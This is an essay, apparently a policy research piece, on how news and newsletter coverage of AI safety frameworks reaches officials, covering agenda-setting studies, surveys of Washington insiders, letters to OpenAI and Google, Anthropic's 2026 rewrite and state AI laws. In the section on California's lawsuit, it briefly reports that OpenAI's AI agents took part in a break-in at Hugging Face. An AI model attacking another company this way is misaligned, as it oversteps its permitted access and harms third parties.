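Officials can also influence coverage. One of the older studies found that The New York Times followed the US Senate's work on three safety laws rather than leading it. Reporters may write about a framework because legislators are already working on a bill. The evidence has grown since 2006, and the introduction to *Mass Media Effects and the Political Agenda*, a later collection of research, counts more than thirty further studies from 2005 to 2015.

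### Small outlets and personal emails

The best evidence that small publications can matter comes from an experiment on the American public. King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, recruited 48 mostly small news outlets. In each of 35 trials, two to five of them agreed to write about the same subject. The researchers chose two similar weeks, randomly picked one for publication, and compared the number of Twitter posts about the wider policy area in the two weeks.

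About three extra articles per trial led to 13,166 extra posts over the week. That is 62.7 percent of a normal day's posts in that policy area, or 10.4 percent of a normal week's. The effect had faded by the sixth day. Opinion in the posts also moved 2.3 percentage points towards the articles' position.

This is a large effect for a handful of articles, but King and colleagues measured public discussion, not what officials did. They argue that governments respond when many people speak up, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. Their eleven policy areas included immigration, climate and jobs, on which many people already have opinions, but not AI. They also chose weeks they expected to be quiet. Reporters covering a revised framework rarely get a quiet week, and Anthropic's 2026 rewrite came out in a very busy one.

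Sevenans's *How Mass Media Attract Political Elites' Attention* reports her team's 2015 survey of 410 politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. Each politician saw three invented subject lines, labelled at random as either a newspaper article or a personal email, and rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to look at the full text. The subject line was the same in both versions and named the expert body that had produced the information, so neither version had a more credible source.

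The newspaper label raised the rating by 0.59 points, where the average rating was about 6. The effect was largest in Canada, at 0.85, and close to zero in Israel, though the differences between countries weren't statistically significant. Age and party made no clear difference either. The subject mattered more than the label, since an item about gender diversity got less attention than items about housing and education, with or without the newspaper label. Sevenans measured only what politicians said they would read, not whether they acted on it.

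A newsletter doesn't fit neatly into either of her conditions, because it is a publication that arrives as an email. One explanation she offers for the effect is that politicians assume the news reaches their voters. Few would assume this about Transformer, which claimed just over 11,000 subscribers in April 2026. A small newsletter would therefore have to attract officials' attention mainly through its content, and a busy legislator is unlikely to be interested in Anthropic changing "most" to "basic" in a footnote.

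Zoizner, Sheafer and Walgrave found that how much politicians responded to the news depended partly on their goals and on how they saw their role. Their study, *How Politicians’ Attitudes and Goals Moderate Political Agenda Setting by the Media*, covered 197 politicians in the same three countries and used 45,574 parliamentary speeches and 412,112 news articles.

Nobody seems to have studied whether officials noticed coverage of AI safety frameworks, though such a study could be simple. For *What draws political elites' attention and why*, Sevenans, Walgrave and Epping collected a week of news in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, and asked members of parliament which of a random sample of stories they had noticed. A similar survey after Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026 could have shown how many members of Congress knew that the company had dropped its promise to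 pause.

### What Washington reads

Several surveys cover where people in Washington get their information, though their definitions of "insiders" are loose and often include lobbyists. The oldest used here is National Journal's *Washington in the Information Age* (2017). The public affairs firm Avoq surveys insiders regularly. PR Daily's *By the Numbers* describes Avoq's (2024) results, and Avoq's *2026 Media Habits Report* (2026) updates them. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports a survey by the consulting firm Penta Group that covered only federal policymakers and senior staff.

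| Survey | Respondents | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| National Journal, 2017 | 1,190 insiders, 154 of them on Capitol Hill | 76% trusted national media, 63% Washington-focused media, 43% think tanks and 34% trade publications |
| Avoq, 2024 | About 200 insiders | About 65% read newsletters daily, down from about 75% a year earlier |
| Avoq, 2026 | Democratic, Republican and MAGA insiders | Republicans read newsletters significantly more than other news sources, while Democrats preferred news sites |
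| Penta Group, 2026 | 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff | 27% said AI informed their view of a topic, up from 17% in 2025 |

Many of these people read newsletters, but mostly ones about politics. In the 2024 survey, Politico Playbook was the most popular among both parties, and Politico Influence and Punchbowl News AM were also popular. Neither PR Daily nor Avoq's 2026 announcement names an AI newsletter. But 59 percent of the 2024 respondents called national journalists a very big or somewhat big influence on policy decisions, compared with 62 percent for other policy influencers and 58 percent for Google searches.

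Judging by these numbers, specialist publications don't seem to reach most of Washington directly, but they may still influence policy through the few people who work on AI legislation. A committee aide who drafts the clause on safety frameworks matters more than many insiders who skim the headlines, and is more likely to subscribe to a publication like Transformer. A survey of 200 people could easily miss such aides.

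Congressional staff also trust official research. According to The Social Media Monthly's *Congressional Staff Love To Tweet, But Wary Of Social Media*, 90 percent trusted the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, and 88 percent trusted the Congressional Research Service. If either body used a newsletter's analysis in a briefing, the analysis might influence staff more than it would in the newsletter.

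Coverage may also reach officials through chatbots, which would be even harder to trace. In the Penta survey, the most common use of AI was background research on policies and issues, mentioned by 42 percent of respondents. An official who asks a chatbot what OpenAI promised to do about a Critical model might get an answer based on a newsletter, a news article or the framework itself, and may never check which. Any mistake in the original article could then reach the official without the writer's name attached.

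### What officials complained about

The table lists four official reactions to AI companies between 2024 and 2026.

| Official reaction | What officials cited | Likely sources |
|---|---|---|
| Letter from five US senators to OpenAI, July 2024 | Promises and employment practices | News reports and former employees |
| Letter from British lawmakers to Google, August 2025 | Broken promises | PauseAI, an activist group |
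| Reactions in Congress in the week of version 3.0, February 2026 | The Pentagon's demands on Anthropic | News reports and public statements |
| California's lawsuit against OpenAI, November 2026 | Incidents | Company disclosures and outside investigations |

The senators' 2024 letter to Sam Altman is probably the best evidence that American reporting influenced officials. They wrote about recent reports on OpenAI's safety and employment practices and asked, among other things, whether the company still planned to give 20 percent of its computing power to safety research, as it had promised. Two months earlier, Fortune had reported that OpenAI never provided that computing power. The senators could also have heard about this from former employees, some of whom had complained in public, but they at least acknowledged the press as a source.

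The promise about computing power was simple and included a number, and a former employee could tell a reporter whether the company had kept it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had been public for seven months by then, but its rules on when a model's risk level should stop a release were much harder to turn into a question.

### Google's missing safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a report on its safety tests. On April 9, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had gone back on commitments to the US government and at an international summit. At the White House in July 2023, the company had agreed to publish reports on major new models more powerful than existing ones. But the White House commitments set no deadline, as Transformer acknowledged in a correction that spring.

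On April 28, Google added a 17-page document about its tests. TIME later reported that Google had found "significant" though not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. The company mentioned outside testers but didn't name them or say whether they included the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models.

The lawmakers' letter came out on August 29, more than four months after Fortune's article. Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that 60 lawmakers had signed it, including Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a campaigner for digital rights. The signatories argued that releasing the model without details of its safety tests "sets a dangerous precedent" and asked Google to clarify its commitment. They also objected to Google's failure to say whether the Institute had tested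 the model.

The complaint was therefore about broken promises, which MLex's *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers* identifies as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that Google signed in 2024. In the news accounts, the lawmakers don't dispute Google's finding that the model wasn't yet dangerous or cite any of the critical capability levels in the company's Frontier Safety Framework. They didn't need to, because anyone could see that the report was late, whereas challenging Google's finding would have required expertise and probably access to the model.

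TIME had the letter exclusively before publication, so its article can't have led the lawmakers to sign. According to *60 U.K. lawmakers accuse Google of breaking AI safety pledge*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, PauseAI organised the letter, and its British members emailed their MPs to ask for signatures. PauseAI was therefore the most likely source of information for most of the signatories, and some may have known little about the matter beyond what the group told them.

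The earlier coverage may still have mattered by alerting PauseAI. The group could also have noticed the missing report on its own, since anyone who follows new models closely would have looked for one. Either way, the letter shows that a story can reach officials months after it was in the news. Reporters had established the facts in April, and activists kept raising the complaint until August.

TIME's clearest influence was on Google. The company had not answered an earlier media request about whether it had shared the model with governments for testing, but its spokesperson told TIME that Google had shared it with the AI Security Institute and with outside experts including Apollo Research and Dreadnode. The lawmakers therefore got an answer to one of their complaints through a reporter. Their letter and TIME's questions came at the same time, so it is impossible to tell which prompted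 Google's reply.

PauseAI used both channels that Sevenans compared. It collected signatures through personal emails and publicised them in a well-known magazine. But an email from a constituent differs from one from an expert body, and an MP may have reasons to answer it that Sevenans's experiment didn't cover.

### California's lawsuit and the other inquiries of 2026

California's suit against OpenAI cites the Hugging Face break-in, among other incidents. State officials could have learned about the break-in without press coverage, because OpenAI had disclosed its agents' part in it. Coverage may have made it harder to ignore, but an attack by AI agents on another company would probably have interested prosecutors anyway.

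The suit could still depend on the wording of a framework, since SB 53 requires large AI companies to follow the frameworks they publish. Even if the state's lawyers cited OpenAI's promise to halt development of a Critical model, that wouldn't show where they had found it. Fortune had explained the promise in July, but the lawyers could also have read it in the framework or heard about it from the Midas Project.

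It is unclear what prompted the other inquiries into AI companies that year, or whether any cited a threshold or a clause. Officials had their most obvious chance to rule on a clause in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, but none seems to have done so.

### The week of version 3.0

In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, American officials were already watching the company closely for another reason. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had given it until 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to lift its restrictions on military use of Claude. Dario Amodei refused on Thursday. The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, called him a liar with a God complex, and the Financial Times reported that the government might end all its agreements with Anthropic.

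Transformer wrote that headlines about this fight had dominated the week and that the change to the policy was "buried among the news". When it collected reactions from public figures, it quoted Senator Chris Van Hollen, who called the Pentagon's demands "Big Brother on steroids", but it quoted no official on the dropped promise. It also noted that several members of Congress were unhappy about the Pentagon's conduct. One newsletter's selection can't show that no official commented on the policy, but Transformer led its briefing with the policy change and so had good reason to include any such comment.

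Research on political attention helps explain the difference. The Pentagon dispute had a deadline, a threat and two named opponents. Congress oversees the Pentagon, so members had an obvious role in it. The change to Anthropic's policy had no deadline, and nobody in Congress was responsible for a private company's voluntary promise.

Politics also made criticism from officials less likely. Members of Congress who wanted to defend Anthropic against the Pentagon had little reason to attack it in the same week for weakening its safety policy. Officials who thought Anthropic too restrictive were unlikely to complain that it had loosened that policy.

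The dispute may also have brought the rewrite extra attention. Some headlines mentioned both, so people who followed the Pentagon story were very likely to learn that Anthropic had dropped a safety promise, even if they misunderstood why.

Nobody can say how officials would have reacted in a quieter week. They also had plenty of other AI business. In the same briefing, Transformer reported that Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell had reintroduced a bill to give the government's AI testing centre a formal legal basis. Senator Brian Schatz was planning two bills on AI and jobs, and a group of technology companies was about to sign a White House pledge on electricity for data centres. The technology investors Marc Andreessen and Chris Dixon had briefed Senate Republicans. Several of these matters concerned jobs or electricity, which voters understand more easily than a scaling policy.

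Kaplan told Transformer that Anthropic had hoped its original commitments might lead to "some kind of international treaty or legislation", which hadn't yet happened. Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the article, argued that voluntary promises had been meant to give governments the political support to act. He hoped Anthropic's retreat would strengthen the case for rules a company can't discard. If any official drew that conclusion from the coverage, it could take a year or more to show up in a bill.

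Advocates evidently believe that Transformer reaches influential people. The AI Policy Network, a lobbying group, gave it first access to a poll of 6,799 likely voters in competitive districts and states. Asked to choose only between a ban on AI development and no regulation, 62 percent of the voters in competitive House races preferred the ban. Mark Beall, the group's president of government affairs, said the findings put pressure on members of Congress. Transformer advised readers to treat the poll with caution because it came from advocates. The group's choice of outlet doesn't show whether Transformer's readers acted on what they read.

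### The sources behind three state laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 offer a more lasting record than letters, because legislative staff write analyses that often name their sources. No one appears to have counted how often those analyses cite newsletters, news articles, research institutes and the frameworks themselves, so the influence of coverage on the three laws is still unknown.

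The available evidence suggests that officials drew on the frameworks themselves. GovAI sees the frameworks as a foundation for the California, New York and EU laws. It doesn't trace particular clauses to them or mention Illinois, but the similarities are easy to see. California's SB 53 turns the companies' voluntary practice into a duty, and an EU code of practice sets out similar duties in its safety and security chapter.

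A legislator who wanted a model for such rules could have found one on the companies' websites without relying on press coverage. GovAI also notes that Anthropic's later Risk Reports seem broadly consistent with what SB 53 and the EU's code require companies to report.

California's legislators also had expert advice. Governor Gavin Newsom had commissioned a group of academics to report on how to govern advanced AI, and Senator Scott Wiener amended his bill, SB 53, in the summer of 2025 to reflect their recommendations. Their report gave legislators a source they could cite without relying on a journalist, though the academics may have read newsletters themselves.

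SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so the coverage of Anthropic's February rewrite came too late to influence it, but earlier writing might have. Critics had argued since 2023 that companies could change or ignore their voluntary promises, and SB 53 partly addresses this by making companies follow their frameworks. But legislators could have got the same argument from METR or Paul Christiano as easily as from a newsletter.

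A count of citations would probably understate what newsletters contributed, because legislative staff have good reason to cite an official report or a company document instead of the newsletter that led them to it. It could also overstate the influence of newspapers, because staff may add a well-known article to illustrate a problem after the legislator has decided what to do about it.

### Briefings, fellows and lobbyists

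Officials have many ways to learn about frameworks without reading the news. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, used interviews and a survey to study how Congress gets technical advice. Members can ask their own staff, committee staff, the Congressional Research Service and the Government Accountability Office. They also hear from federal agencies, universities, think tanks, nonprofits and lobbyists. Committee staff often assess incoming technical information and connect their colleagues with experts.

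Demand for such help has grown. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says a typical request comes from a staff member whose boss wants to do something on AI but has given no other direction. His organisation runs a fellowship on AI policy for mid-career conservative staff and helps sponsor a network for more senior people, with dinners, expert talks and trips to San Francisco. Staff with so little guidance are likely to adopt the first clear account they hear, and a think tank can provide one at these events.

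Universities offer similar training. House Committee on Ethics records (2026) include a February 6 letter inviting a policy assistant on the House science committee to an MIT seminar on AI for senior congressional staff, less than three weeks before Anthropic published version 3.0 of its framework. One invitation isn't evidence about that framework, but it shows how a committee aide can hear from experts directly rather than through journalists.

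Companies can also reach officials without press coverage. Bordelon (2023) reported for Politico that large technology companies, including Microsoft, were helping to fund fellows who worked on AI policy in key Senate offices, with the money passing through a science nonprofit. According to figures from the advocacy group Public Citizen, which Transformer reported in the week of version 3.0, 26 percent of federal lobbyists worked on AI in 2025, and their number had risen by 168 percent since 2022.

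Some officials also know things that reporters don't. Staff at the AI Security Institute could test Gemini 2.5 Pro themselves, and Anthropic had planned to share its confidential list of worrying capabilities with bodies like it. Specialists in government therefore don't much need a newsletter to explain a threshold, though they may still learn from a newsletter that a company has changed one.

Whatever officials know about clauses and thresholds probably came from direct sources rather than the press. A company or an evaluator can take an aide through the text line by line and answer questions, which an article can't do. Press coverage is more likely to have influenced when officials acted and which promises they raised. The senators' question about computing power and the lawmakers' complaint about a missing report both followed stories simple enough to sum up in one sentence.

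These routes also overlap. Reporters quote some of the same experts who brief legislators, as Transformer did with Hammond. An advocate can send an aide an article to show that a complaint is serious, and an aide who has just read about a broken promise may be more willing to take the advocate's call. The article would then have mattered even if the aide learned everything about the clause from the advocate, and neither would have any reason to cite it.
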